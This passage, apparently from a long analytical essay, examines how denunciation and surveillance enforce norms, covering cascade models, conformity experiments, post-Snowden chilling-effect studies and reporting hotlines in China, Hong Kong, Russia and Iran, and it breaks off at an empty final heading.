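Centola and colleagues illustrate the process with a block of fifteen people, which we can picture as five rows of three houses. Believers live in the middle houses of rows 2, 3 and 4. To simplify, we assume every opponent has a conviction of 0.2. An opponent then complies when two of his eight neighbours are enforcing (0.25), and also enforces when three are (0.375).

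| Step | Houses | Neighbours enforcing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The three believers | 0 | See at least six neighbours breaking the norm and start enforcing |
| 2 | Left and right of row 3 | 3 | Comply and enforce |
| 3 | Left and right of rows 2 and 4 | 3 | Comply and enforce |
| 4 | Middle of rows 1 and 5 | 3 | Comply and enforce |
| 5 | The four corners | 3 | Comply and enforce |

Households beyond the block soon face three enforcers too, so the norm keeps spreading. Once everyone around them complies, the believers stop enforcing, and the opponents keep the norm going by themselves. If only two believers had lived there, side by side, their neighbours would have faced at most two enforcers and complied without pressing anyone else, so the norm would have stopped there.

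In the full simulation, five believers among 1,000 people could start a cascade if they lived close together, but not if they were scattered at random or if everyone could see everyone else. Adding an equal number of equally stubborn opponents did not stop the cascades. But when Centola and colleagues replaced more than about 1 per cent of the ties between neighbours with random ones, which linked distant strangers, the cascades shrank, and above 10 per cent they disappeared. People with distant contacts had a more accurate picture of general opinion and faced less concentrated pressure from any one group.

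The norm also collapsed when long-standing enforcers came to believe in it. Sincere converts had nothing to prove, so they stopped pressing the others.

These results depend on the numbers in the model. If the burden of enforcing were set at 0.25 instead of 0.125, three enforcing neighbours would sway about a third of opponents instead of two-thirds. Making a formal report can be far riskier than sneering at someone, and officials jailed some Russians after they accused others. The model therefore describes gossip and shunning better than denunciation to the police, except where keeping silent is also dangerous.

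Centola and colleagues also mention a contrary finding from a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives. Members judged others' support for the food rules more accurately when the cooperative encouraged local contact, because people admitted to close friends that they broke the rules. Fear of informants would discourage such admissions.

### The wine test

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested the assumptions about motive in a laboratory. They gave 52 students three cups of the same non-alcoholic wine, labelled A, B and C, with vinegar added to C. On a computer, each student saw ratings from four invented fellow tasters, who praised A and rated B worse than C. After the student gave a rating, a fifth invented taster dissented by rating A and B equally. Finally, the students graded one another's skill as tasters, either publicly or in private.

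Twenty-seven students rated B below A. When their grades were public, they graded the dissenter lower than the tasters who had gone along with the group, but when the grades were private, they favoured the dissenter. Students who had not conformed preferred the dissenter in both conditions.

A second experiment had 76 students rate a deliberately meaningless academic text attributed to an invented Harvard professor. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56, where an A is 4, while those who rated it publicly, after four favourable opinions, gave it 2.73. Again, the students who had conformed were harsher on a dissenter in public than in private.

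In a third experiment, 45 students guessed how much a person who had publicly praised a text liked it in private. They guessed that he liked it more if he had also marked down a critic (7.73 on a ten-point scale, against 6.31). Enforcing the norm therefore made him look more sincere. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that this argument implies that some people will enforce a group's norms as long as the group has insecure members.

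The experiments support the proposed motive, but under mild conditions. The students were strangers and had nothing to lose by enforcing. In the wine test, 11 students rated B above A, so some of those who rated B below A may have done so by chance rather than because of the group. In a pilot study, the invented tasters praised the vinegary wine, and the students refused to agree. Willer and colleagues conclude that false enforcement probably requires some doubt about the truth, unless the pressure is stronger. Doubt is common when the accusation is disloyalty, because nobody can directly observe another person's opinions.

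### Wikipedia and Google after Snowden

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear being watched or reported. On 6 June 2013, *The Guardian* began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from nine large technology companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, so researchers could study how people's behaviour changed when they learned about it.

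Jonathon Penney, a fellow at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles in a 2016 study. He chose them by matching them to terms related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", on a US government list for monitoring social media. The data ran from January 2012 to August 2014 and covered 81 million page views. He fitted this equation:

monthly views = β0 + β1 × month + β2 × (after June 2013) + β3 × (months since June 2013) + error

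Here β2 measures a sudden jump or fall, and β3 a change in the trend.

| Wikipedia articles | Fall in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | over 30% |
| The same without "Hamas" | just under 25% |
| The 30 most likely to worry readers | about 26% |
| Domestic security agencies | about 19%, possibly chance |
| All of English Wikipedia | about 15% |

He removed "Hamas" because its readership rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Subtracting the general fall leaves a drop of roughly 10 per cent that the revelations might explain.

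The comparison with articles on security agencies is weaker evidence than Penney suggests. He treats their 19 per cent fall as insignificant, but it is not far from the 26 per cent fall for the terrorism articles. When he corrected for the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the last, the falls became 7 per cent for the security articles and 25 per cent for the terrorism articles. The terrorism articles therefore fell by 7 or 18 percentage points more, depending on the method. His equation also does not account for seasonal changes in reading.

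The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. If the article "Hamas" is excluded, monthly views rose by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. If it is included, the trend did not change significantly.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Marthews and Tucker examined Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners during 2013. The terms came from the same government list, Google's most popular searches and a list of personally embarrassing topics. Nearly 6,000 online workers rated how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government or a friend.

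Searches for the terms that seemed most likely to get someone into trouble with the government fell by about 10 per cent. Searches for embarrassing terms fell less, and mainly outside the United States. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker put the fall in government-sensitive searches in the United States at about 5 per cent. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. Google published only an index of relative popularity, so nobody could work out how many fewer searches people had made.

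### Small effects and self-reports

In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker explain why mass surveillance might frighten people less than older methods. They note that a driver may panic at the sight of a police car, because it signals interest in him personally, but hardly react to a programme that watches everyone. They conclude that mass surveillance still had a meaningful effect. A neighbour who might report him is more like the police car, so the studies of 2013 are probably better evidence about distant, automated watching than about denunciation.

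In surveys, only a minority reported changing their behaviour. In November 2013, 28 per cent of the members who answered a survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, said they had censored themselves because of the revelations. Among German internet users, distrust of how governments and companies process data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only a minority said they had changed how they managed their personal data. People may not notice that they have become more careful, or may not want to admit it. They may also exaggerate their caution to protest against surveillance. The 415 people who rated Penney's topics said how likely they would be to avoid each one under surveillance, and their answers averaged 2.62 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint of his scale.

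The search and page-view figures avoid this problem, but they show only what people read, not what they say or whom they meet. They are also averages that include millions of people with little reason to worry. A 10 per cent fall could mean that everyone searched a little less or that some people stopped altogether. If those who stopped were journalists, activists or members of a suspected minority, the loss to public debate would be much greater than the average suggests.

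### When surveillance produces dissent

Some people respond to surveillance by resisting it. In the summer and autumn of 2013, the number of daily users of Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website, rose from under one million to just over five million, then settled at two to three million. Few people resisted this way, since even at its peak Tor's traffic was about one five-hundredth of Google's daily searches. Disapproval was more common. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who opposed the NSA's surveillance programmes rose from 44 per cent in July 2013 to 53 per cent the following January. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued over the NSA's surveillance.

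These reactions followed the exposure of a secret programme in a country where people could protest without much danger. Exposure also helped Wolfgang Templin, whom the Stasi left alone after *Der Spiegel* reported its harassment of him. Under harsher governments, opposition may stay hidden for years. In Kuran's model, a regime's threats keep public opposition, S, low but don't change what people privately want, so the fear that produces obedience also leaves the government ignorant of its own weakness. He adds that revolutionary governments repress even people who had risked their lives for the revolution, partly because they remember how quickly their predecessors lost support.

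Successful revolts are a biased sample, however. Historians write about Iran in 1979 and Eastern Europe in 1989, but when fear keeps would-be protesters at home, there is no revolt to study. These cases therefore show that repression can fail suddenly but not how often it backfires.

### Schneier on AI and moral change

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in a 2026 essay, *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, that AI will make the chilling effect of surveillance much stronger. He expects systems that combine cameras, face recognition and databases to detect any breach of the rules, link it to a person's official record and punish it at once. AI can also analyse the content of conversations, which used to require human analysts. Schneier draws on a new book by Penney, who argues that this effect is stronger when surveillance is personalised,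 uncertain in its scope and backed by authority.

His main concern is moral change. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana went from being illegal and seen as immoral, to illegal but seen as moral, and then to legal and seen as moral. The middle stage depended on people who broke the law and showed others that nothing terrible followed. If surveillance had caught or deterred all of them, the majority would have had no example to learn from.

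The essay offers no measurements, but several findings bear on its argument. D'Acunto and colleagues' evidence that people from heavily watched East German counties still conform more would fit the argument, though their result on sexuality came from a small sample. Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, studied the middle stage in a laboratory experiment. They changed participants' private preferences until most held a once-unpopular opinion, and found that members of the new majority could still follow the old norm. The wine test suggests that some of them would also punish the first person to break that norm.

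History gives less support to Schneier's forecast. The FBI tapped telephones, opened letters and ran informants against alleged communists in the 1950s and 1960s, yet the American counterculture grew up in the same period. Schneier replies that those methods were archaic and that AI surveillance has no real precedent. That is a fair reason not to rely on the comparison, but it also makes the Stasi's effects uncertain evidence for his forecast. Kuran's theory suggests that private opinion could instead keep changing unseen, in which case the public norm would last longer than it otherwise would and then collapse abruptly.

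## Hotlines and online reporting in China, Hong Kong and Russia, 2000s to 2026

Denouncing someone used to take effort and often courage. Frau H. had to go to the Gestapo in person, and in seventeenth-century Russia officials could jail an accuser along with the man he accused. Today a Hong Kong resident can photograph a poster, send the picture to the national security police from a phone and hear nothing more about it. China and Russia run similar services. All three governments publish some figures on how many reports they receive, but much less about what happens to them.

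### Cash for tips on spies

China's Ministry of State Security opened a national hotline, 12339, in November 2015. In April 2017, Beijing authorities began offering up to 500,000 yuan, then about $73,000, for useful leads on espionage, according to Global Voices' *China's Latest Step to Root Out Foreign Spies* (2017). The Japanese business bulletin ARC Watching reported in *中国､報奨額200万円の密告奨励制度を新設* (2022) that the scheme brought in nearly 5,000 tips in a year.

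In June 2022 China's Ministry of State Security issued national rules on rewards for reporting threats to national security. People can report by telephone, on a website, by post or in person. The ministry encourages them to give their real names but also accepts anonymous reports. To earn a reward, a report must tell the authorities something new and help them prevent or stop a threat. It must also have a clear target or verifiable leads, according to Ma's *China offers rewards of over US$15,000 for national security tip-offs*. Radio Free Asia's *China sets up hotline with financial rewards for 'national security' tip-offs* adds that the ministry pays nothing for inaccurate information or to people whose job already obliges them to investigate.

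The system fits Bergemann's coercion model because it offers rewards, but they work differently from the incentives he studied. A Russian prisoner could stop a beating by shouting that he knew of treason, even if he knew of none. The Chinese ministry pays only after it has checked the report, so a caller who invents a spy should earn nothing. He also loses little if he is anonymous, and the ministry still has to investigate his report.

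The ministry has paid rewards to just over 800 people since 2019, or about 100 a year in a country of 1.4 billion, according to Global Times' *More than 800 people honored for reporting activities endangering national security* (2026). They included a ride-hailing driver whose passenger was secretly photographing a sensitive site, fishermen who pulled surveillance devices out of the sea, and a student who reported the sale of state secrets. The ministry says the number of reports keeps rising but gave no total, so outsiders can't work out how likely a caller is to be paid.

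Because so few people win the reward, the offer probably matters most as publicity. The 2022 rules directed security officers to work with broadcasters and social media platforms to raise citizens' enthusiasm for reporting. CISTEC's *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足（その 2）* (2023), a Japanese commentary on the stricter Counter-Espionage Law that took effect in July 2023, describes how the ministry then used a new official site to appeal for reports.

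### Pei's estimate of China's informants

The political scientist Minxin Pei, whose book *The Sentinel State* appeared in 2024, has tried to estimate how many people regularly report to the Chinese authorities. He explained his method in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). Most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions publish yearbooks of their achievements, including those in law enforcement, and some inadvertently disclose how many informants they have. From these figures, Pei estimated that *xinxiyuan* ("information personnel"), the most common kind of informant, make up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. Most are unpaid.

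Pei calls this a rough estimate. It could be too high, because counties that publish the number may have larger networks than those that don't, and officials with a quota to meet may enrol people who never report anything. But it leaves out the informants whom the police recruit themselves, so it could also be too low.

Much of the information that *xinxiyuan* pass on is more ordinary than the word "informant" suggests. In an interview with Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, Pei estimated that about 3 per cent of what they report concerns political enemies, such as dissidents or members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The rest covers what is going on in society and warns officials of possible trouble. The *xinxiyuan* make up about the same share of the population as the Stasi's informants did in 1989, but the comparison is loose because Stasi officers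 chose each informant individually and met each one every few weeks.

The police also run the *teqing* (special intelligence personnel) and the *ermu* (the "ears and eyes" of officers on the beat). In Shaanxi province, according to a police gazette found by Pei, about 10 per cent infiltrated suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40 per cent watched places such as railway stations, libraries and shopping malls, and the remaining half reported what they heard to their handlers.

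Pei argues that China's surveillance system depends more on labour and organisation than on face recognition and big data. China's secret police is small for the size of the country. To match East Germany's ratio of secret police staff to population, it would need some 8.5 million people, whereas China has about 2 million uniformed police of all kinds. The party compensates by giving surveillance tasks to neighbourhood committees, universities and state-owned companies. Before a politically sensitive date, such as the annual session of the national legislature, a local government may assign five people to watch one person.

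The grid system works on the same principle. Officials divide a city into grids of roughly 1,000 people and assign each an attendant, who patrols it and reports problems with safety, sanitation or "social stability" through a smartphone app. Pei considers the system unfinished because the attendants cost money and somebody has to combine their reports.

He thinks cameras and phone tracking are easier to defeat than informants. A mask or hat confuses a camera and foil blocks a phone's signal, but nobody can take such precautions against a colleague they don't know is an informant. Cameras in a dusty country also need constant cleaning. Local governments pay about 85 per cent of the domestic security budget, and many are short of money.

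There are two objections to this thesis. First, yearbooks mention informants, but the technical workings of the surveillance systems are, as Pei himself says, highly classified, so a researcher who works from yearbooks will see more of the labour than of the software. Dörner gives a similar warning about historians who spend years with Gestapo files. Second, Pei concedes that technology makes the Chinese state more capable than the Stasi, since the police in Shanghai know that a traveller has arrived from Beijing as soon as he switches on his phone.

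The other objection is that the technology has changed since Pei gave these interviews in early 2024. Schneier expects AI to take over the analysis of conversations, work that people do in Pei's account. That would weaken the argument for human analysts more than the argument for human observers, because the police can still learn of a remark made at a kitchen table with no device nearby only from someone who heard it.

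Pei accepts that the system has limits. It watches people officials already consider a threat, and the protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 took Beijing by surprise. He estimates that two official watch lists cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 per cent of the population. He thinks an economic slump that drove another 1 per cent to protest could overwhelm the system.

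### Seventeen million reports a month

Chinese internet users also report what other people post. They can complain to social media platforms, local offices or a reporting centre run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The centre adds up the reports every month. It counted 16.861 million in April 2026, or about 560,000 a day (GMT8 Press, *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports*, 2026). The total was 17.994 million in May (Legal Daily, *今年5月全国受理网络举报1799.4万件*, 2026) and 17.972 million in August (王, *今年8月全国受理网络举报1797.2万件*, 2026). In October it was 9.4% lower than a year earlier (王, *今年10月全国受理网络举报同比下降9.4%*, 2026).

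| Month in 2026 | All reports | Change on a year earlier | Received by platforms | Received by the central office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 16.86 million | −6.3% | 94% | 453,000 |
| May | 17.99 million | −1.7% | 94% | 586,000 |
| August | 17.97 million | −7.7% | 93% | 744,000 |
| October | 17.62 million | −9.4% | 93% | 762,000 |

The centre says these 17 million reports a month concern pornography, gambling, infringement of rights, rumours and other illegal or harmful material. Most of them probably do, so the total should not be read as a count of political denunciations. The regulator publishes no breakdown by category, as *China — CIIRC online-report statistics*, a site that tracks the series, points out, so outsiders cannot verify the description. "Rumour" can also have a broad meaning in a country that censors the news. Even if one report in a hundred concerned political speech,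 that would make about 170,000 a month.

Private companies read almost all of these reports first. In August the large commercial platforms alone received 14.4 million, or 86.5 per cent of the platforms' share. Someone who reports a post to a platform usually wants the company to delete it or close an account, and the company can do either without identifying the author. Getting from observation to sanction therefore takes far fewer steps than in a police case. The published figures count all reports that the platforms and offices accepted for handling, so they don't show what share of the complaints was justified.

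The totals were lower than a year earlier in all four months, although reporting had become no harder. The number reaching the central office rose by two-thirds over the same months. The centre has not explained either change.

### Hong Kong's national security hotline

Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020. It covers secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, all broadly defined, with penalties up to life imprisonment. On 5 November the police opened a hotline for reporting these offences.

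The Hong Kong police's national security hotline accepts text messages, emails and WeChat messages, with photographs and recordings attached. The police do not reply. They promise not to collect the sender's personal data or pass anything to third parties, according to *Official Launch of National Security Department Reporting Hotline*. But a text message comes with a phone number, so the sender's anonymity depends on the police keeping that promise. Before the launch, the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police to launch national security hotline for public* cited sources as saying that only national security officers would handle the information.

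The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong national security law* reported that the hotline received more than 1,000 tips by 6 p.m. on its first day, although many people could not get through on WeChat. The Democratic Party lawmaker Lam Cheuk-ting feared that the hotline would set citizens against one another and deepen the law's chilling effect. A government source had earlier described a similar effect as an advantage, telling the newspaper that suspects would be deterred because "there will be eyes and ears everywhere".

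The Hong Kong Police Force's national security hotline had received more than 40,000 tips by the end of December 2020 and more than 200,000 by its first anniversary, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong national security police hotline received over 200,000 tips* (2021). By the end of 2025 the total exceeded 1.1 million, according to *National Security*, a chapter of the force's annual review. The hotline received roughly 700 tips a day in its first eight weeks, 550 a day over its first year and a little under 600 a day from then to the end of 2025.

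It is surprising that the number of tips held steady, because the authorities had meanwhile jailed the leaders of the democracy movement or driven them abroad. If the tips reflected organised opposition, they should have become rarer. They may instead concern smaller matters, such as a slogan on a T-shirt, or come from a core of people who report repeatedly. The police publish neither the subjects of the tips nor the number of people who send them.

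Between July 2020 and the end of 2025 the national security police arrested 385 people. There is no evidence that the tips led to these arrests, so the ratio of about 2,900 tips per arrest does not measure the hotline's effect. Officers had arrested 28 people before the hotline opened, and Radio Free Asia reported that many arrests followed public attacks in media loyal to the Communist Party. The government's announcement, *5 arrested under security law* (2026), reports that police arrested five people in Mong Kok in July 2026 after customs officers intercepted a shipment of books from overseas that they considered seditious. The police say the hotline has made "substantial contributions" to national security but do not say how many cases began with it.

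Outsiders cannot easily trace the cases, because the police increasingly make national security arrests without announcing them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong*, a statement from June 2026. The official totals also differ. The police review puts prosecutions at about 60 per cent of the 385, or some 230 people. HKCNA's *香港國安法公佈實施6年以來394人涉危害國安被捕* (2026), which relays an article by the Ministry of State Security, gives 394 arrests by early April 2026, with 208 prosecutions and 180 convictions. The two sources may define prosecution differently.

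Arrest figures also leave out reports that lead officers only to warn or question somebody or open a file. The hotline can frighten people even when it leads to no arrests. Each announcement of a new total suggests to residents that many of their neighbours are willing to report, although one person may have sent hundreds of the tips.

Hong Kong's police run a separate anti-terrorism hotline, which also rewards some callers. It received over 28,000 tips after its launch in June 2022, including reports of suspected weapons and of a suitcase left by a road, according to Hong Kong Free Press. Officers have also contacted 67 logistics companies to make their staff more alert to suspicious people and parcels. This approach resembles the abandoned American TIPS plan.

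### The FSB's hotlines

Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, runs a national "Telephone of Trust" in Moscow and further lines in the regions. It published figures for 2025 in February 2026, and Charter 97's *Russians Handed Over 150 Thousand Denunciations Against Each Other To The FSB* (2026) gives the split between the national and regional lines.

| FSB hotline, 2025 | Calls | Judged operationally significant | Share |
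|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 68,785 | 455 | 0.7% |
| Regional | 77,772 | 15,233 | 19.6% |
| Both | 146,557 | 15,688 | 10.7% |

*Russia's FSB Says Tip-Offs Climbed to Almost 150K in 2025* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the total was a third higher than in 2024 and that regional calls rose by 88 per cent. These figures imply that calls to the central line hardly changed and that the growth came from the regions, where the FSB says agents of Ukraine have been setting fire to railways and other targets.

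Not all of the 147,000 calls were denunciations, although headlines described them that way. The FSB classed about nine-tenths of them as requests for information and similar calls. It also said that it had saved 6,193 people from fraudsters who posed as FSB officers, sometimes with a faked FSB number, and many callers to the central line may have wanted to check whether the officer who had rung them was genuine. The 10.7 per cent that the FSB counted as significant therefore does not show what share of accusations were correct, because the remaining calls include both mistaken accusations and calls that accused nobody, and the agency alone decided what was significant.

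After further checks, the authorities prosecuted 18 people on terrorism and sabotage charges, or about one for every 870 significant calls. Some of the other significant calls may have provided background for existing cases. The FSB also opened 20 criminal cases over knowingly false reports. Charter 97 describes these as false bomb threats. If that is right, they are not evidence of how often the FSB punishes people who falsely accuse a neighbour.

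### Complaints about words

Most of the denunciations that worry Russian journalists go to the police, prosecutors, employers and Roskomnadzor, the regulator of communications and the media. Since March 2022 Russian law has punished "discrediting" the army, and people report anti-war remarks to all of them. Roskomnadzor received 86,000 complaints in 2024 and 252,000 in 2025, according to *Komsomolskaya Pravda* figures cited in *Denunciation of Some Russians by Others has Tripled Over the Last Year* (Goble, 2026). The tripling may be less dramatic than it looks, because *The Moscow Times* put the number for 2022 at nearly 300,000. Either complaints dropped steeply and then recovered, or the two newspapers counted different things.

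The newspaper's journalist, Dina Karpitskaya, also found companies that denounce people for a fee. One offered to comb through her target's online posts and, if she paid, to keep him busy answering to the police and other agencies. The customer evidently pays for the trouble an investigation causes, whatever its result. The artist in Düsseldorf who spent 12 days in a Gestapo cell over two caricatures suffered that kind of harm without being convicted.

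A few people write a large share of the complaints that become public. The independent Russian outlet iStories found at least 3,500 between February 2022 and May 2024, according to Meduza's summary, *'The state encourages it'*. Public figures wrote only 7.6 per cent of them, though one, Ekaterina Mizulina of the Safe Internet League, filed 148 in two years. A single anonymous Telegram channel with 5,600 followers accounted for 70 per cent. Such channels post a target's details with a template complaint for followers to copy and send. The iStories figure counts public posts, each of which may have produced hundreds of complaints or none, and excludes private letters to the police.

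The best-known serial denouncer writes under the name Anna Korobkova and has complained to employers about academics who talk to independent media. One target was the anthropologist Alexandra Arkhipova, who studies denunciation.

Arkhipova sorts denouncers by whether they seek material, emotional or moral gain. She thinks most are ordinary people seeking emotional gain, who want to hurt an adversary and have the police settle a private conflict. Members of the Telegram channels instead told iStories about civic duty and making Russia "cleaner". Both accounts may be accurate, since people who write to strangers' employers all day differ from people who report the man upstairs. But the channel members had the same reason to claim patriotism as the Duisburg woman who introduced herself to the Gestapo as truly German.

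One of Arkhipova's examples is a message in a residents' chat group from a man who was fed up with a television that blared all night. He threatened to call the police and say that somebody was playing Ukrainian songs at full volume, because otherwise they might ignore the call. Arkhipova argues that people who expect the police to be corrupt or indifferent "privatize" the state's means of repression.

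In July 2023 a colleague hit Yaroslav Levchenko, a fisherman from Kamchatka, on the head with a bottle while Levchenko was trying to break up a drunken fight on their ship. When Levchenko reported the attack after leaving hospital, he found that colleagues had already accused him of opposing the war. The police arrested him in August, and the man who had hit him became a witness in the case. A friend confirmed that Levchenko opposed the war, so the accusation was probably both true and self-serving.

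Some reporting in Russia is compulsory. According to Charter 97, the airline Rossiya ordered staff to denounce colleagues with anti-war views, and Penza State University told its employees to report acquaintances who behaved strangely. In the Nizhny Novgorod region, officials who report an attempted bribe have received a bonus of half their salary since January 2026. Bribery is a serious crime, and many democracies pay for similar information. The airline's order is closer to the Soviet law that made it an offence not to inform.

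### A decoy that kept the reports

In January 2023 an anonymous Russian IT specialist living in exile launched My Denunciation, an app that imitated the state portal through which Russians file complaints. It kept whatever people submitted and sent nothing to the police. The resulting collection is useful because no authority sorted it, whereas official figures cover only what an authority chooses to count.

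The app received more than 5,000 reports. Many condemned denunciation, but about 1,000, or one in five, were genuine attempts to report friends, relatives or neighbours. The sample is small, and it is unusual because the app became known as satire and attracted people who wanted to mock it. The count of genuine reports also depends on someone's judgement of which were sincere. Even so, the sample shows that a form anyone can fill in within a minute collects much besides accusations, and that a person has to read each entry to tell the difference.

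### Reading a report and checking it

None of these authorities publishes how many people handle its reports, but the volume of reports gives a rough idea of the staff needed. Hong Kong receives 590 tips a day on average, which 12 people working eight-hour shifts could read at ten minutes each. If each tip took one officer a week to find the person reported, speak to witnesses and look at the evidence, the same flow would occupy more than 4,000 officers permanently. Spending one minute on each report to the Chinese platforms would take about 1,650 people working full time. A minute is enough to recognise pornography or a casino advertisement, but not to establish whether a rumour about a local official is true.

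Judging by the volume of reports, even rich police states have the resources to read what they receive but not to check it. The FSB's results are consistent with this, since officers set aside nine calls in ten and prosecuted 18 people for sabotage and terrorism from the rest. As reporting gets easier, the gap between the reports police read and those they can check grows.

An authority that cannot check every report has to choose which ones to pursue, and people learn how it chooses. The resident with the noisy neighbour assumed that the police would ignore a complaint about noise but respond to one about Ukrainian music. Frau H. reasoned the same way in 1939 when she told the Gestapo that her violent husband was a leftist. If officers give priority to reports containing certain words, callers will use those words, and triage will become less accurate as more people understand it. Software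 could sort tips faster, but the tips would still contain the same wording.

Some reports are easy to check, but someone still has to be free to do it. One recent May, a Moscow woman reported her 83-year-old neighbour for displaying a Ukrainian flag in her window. The neighbour had shaded her flowers with two pieces of cardboard, one yellow and one blue. Anyone who visited the flat could have seen this at once.

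## Cameras, face recognition and citizen reports together, 2010s to 2026

The Moscow woman who reported the cardboard in her neighbour's window knew whose window it was. People usually cannot identify a stranger they see breaking a rule in the street, so most such acts used to go unpunished. Cameras linked to government registers can now identify the person. Iran has combined such registers with citizen reports to enforce its rule that women cover their hair.

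### From an image to a name

Face recognition software finds a face in a picture and converts it into a list of numbers called a template. Engineers train the software on large collections of photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people do not. A passport gate compares a traveller's template with one stored template. To identify a stranger, the software compares the template with every entry in a database and returns those whose similarity score exceeds a threshold the operator sets.

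A face recognition match is a probability. Raising the threshold for a match gives fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police want. Larger databases also produce more false matches. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract under which a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a face recognition system covering at least 30 million people. If two strangers had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a single search of that database would return about 30 wrong people. Someone would then have to choose among them or raise the threshold.

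Number-plate readers photograph a car's plate and use software to read the characters, and the vehicle register then supplies the owner's name and address. The reading is easy to check, but the owner may have been at home while his daughter drove. Blaming him for her driving would be the same mistake the drought town makes if it fines Mr Bell for his lodger's use of the hose. Phones can also identify people, because each SIM card carries a code that the mobile operator can link to a subscriber.

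Once a computer has a person's name, it can look up their phone number and send a warning or a fine at almost no cost, but taking away a car still requires an officer and a place to keep it.

### The Nazer app

In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died after Iran's morality police detained her for allegedly wearing her headscarf improperly. Security forces killed more than 500 people while suppressing the protests that followed, according to AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026). Many women then stopped covering their hair, and the authorities became wary of arresting them in large numbers. "There are just too many of them," a journalist told the Stimson Center, an American think tank. According to the center, the authorities have shifted from mass detention towards warnings by text message.

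The police kept up street patrols for a time. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), they launched the Noor plan in April 2024, sending officers across the country to confront unveiled women, and a human rights organisation counted at least 618 arrests under the plan that year. The mission also obtained a copy of Nazer, a mobile app available through the police command's website for officers and members of the public vetted by the authorities. Shaheen Sardar Ali, a member of the mission, described these vetted users in UN News' *Iran protests* as more or less normal citizens.

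The Nazer app lets vetted users report a woman with uncovered hair in a passing car by entering the place, date, time and number plate. The app flags the vehicle online and alerts the police. It also texts the registered owner in real time to report a violation of the hijab laws and warn that the car may be impounded if the owner ignores the message. The police originally used Nazer for private vehicles, and an update in September 2024 extended it to ambulances, taxis and public transport.

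The user reports what he saw without needing to know who the woman is, because her name comes from the vehicle register. The message goes out immediately, so nobody can have checked the report first. A driver quoted by EA WorldView received a message giving her number plate and the exact time and place of the alleged offence. She complained that "you don't know who has reported you" and that the police never seemed to have proof.

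Her position resembles that of defendants whose accusers' names the Spanish Inquisition kept secret. If she was wearing a scarf that afternoon, she has little evidence beyond her word. A mistyped digit could send the warning to someone who was nowhere near, and a vetted user with a grudge could report a car that never left the garage. The vetting presumably keeps out pranksters, but it may also favor users who are eager to find offenders. The rate of false reports is unknown.

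Nazer users are closer to informants than to callers to Hong Kong's hotline, because the authorities approve them in advance and they can report as often as they like. According to the mission, the scheme is part of a wider effort to enlist businesses and private individuals in monitoring, which the state portrays as a civic duty.

Warnings far outnumber arrests. More than one million women received texts threatening to confiscate their vehicles after cameras recorded them without headscarves, according to reports cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. To impound even a tenth of those vehicles, the police would have had to tow and store 100,000 of them, so the threat works only as long as most recipients believe it.

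### Drones, a university gate and phones

The UN mission also found that in April 2024 the authorities flew drones over public places in Tehran and the south of the country to check whether women were wearing the hijab. That month, officials reportedly installed face recognition software at the gate of Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran to monitor female students.

A university gate suits face recognition better than a street. Students pass close to the camera, and the university probably has a photograph of each of them. If the chance of a false match is one in a million for each comparison, about one in every hundred searches among 10,000 students would return a false match. The university can also punish a student without going to court.

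It is less clear how much face recognition Iran uses elsewhere. CFR writes that the morality police used it frequently. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that the police campaign of 2025 relied instead on number plates, vehicle ownership records, mobile phone data and civil registries. One of the campaign's main systems, Shahkar, links SIM cards to national identity numbers. The two accounts may describe different years. Outsiders can also easily confuse the two methods, because a warning text about a car looks the same whether software recognised the driver's face or only the plate.

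In Isfahan, women also received hijab warnings unrelated to cars. Filter.Watch (2025) concluded that officials had recorded SIM codes from phones and national identity numbers from cards, then matched these to names and phone numbers with the help of mobile operators and government databases. The local head of the office for the promotion of virtue denied using the city's surveillance cameras. *With hijab warnings via text, Iran expands digital surveillance on women* (Sinaiee, 2025) reported that by May 2025 dozens of women in Tehran and Shiraz had received similar messages, one of them while visiting her father's grave early in the morning.

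According to the UN mission, judges increasingly summoned women in the second half of 2024 on the basis of "pictures submitted by the police" or reports from the security forces. Most were fined, and at least one lost her bank account. The authorities also identified women without surveillance cameras. Roshnak Alishah posted a video of herself, without a headscarf, confronting a motorcyclist who had assaulted her. The authorities arrested her and gave her 14 lashes.

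### Defiance in 2026

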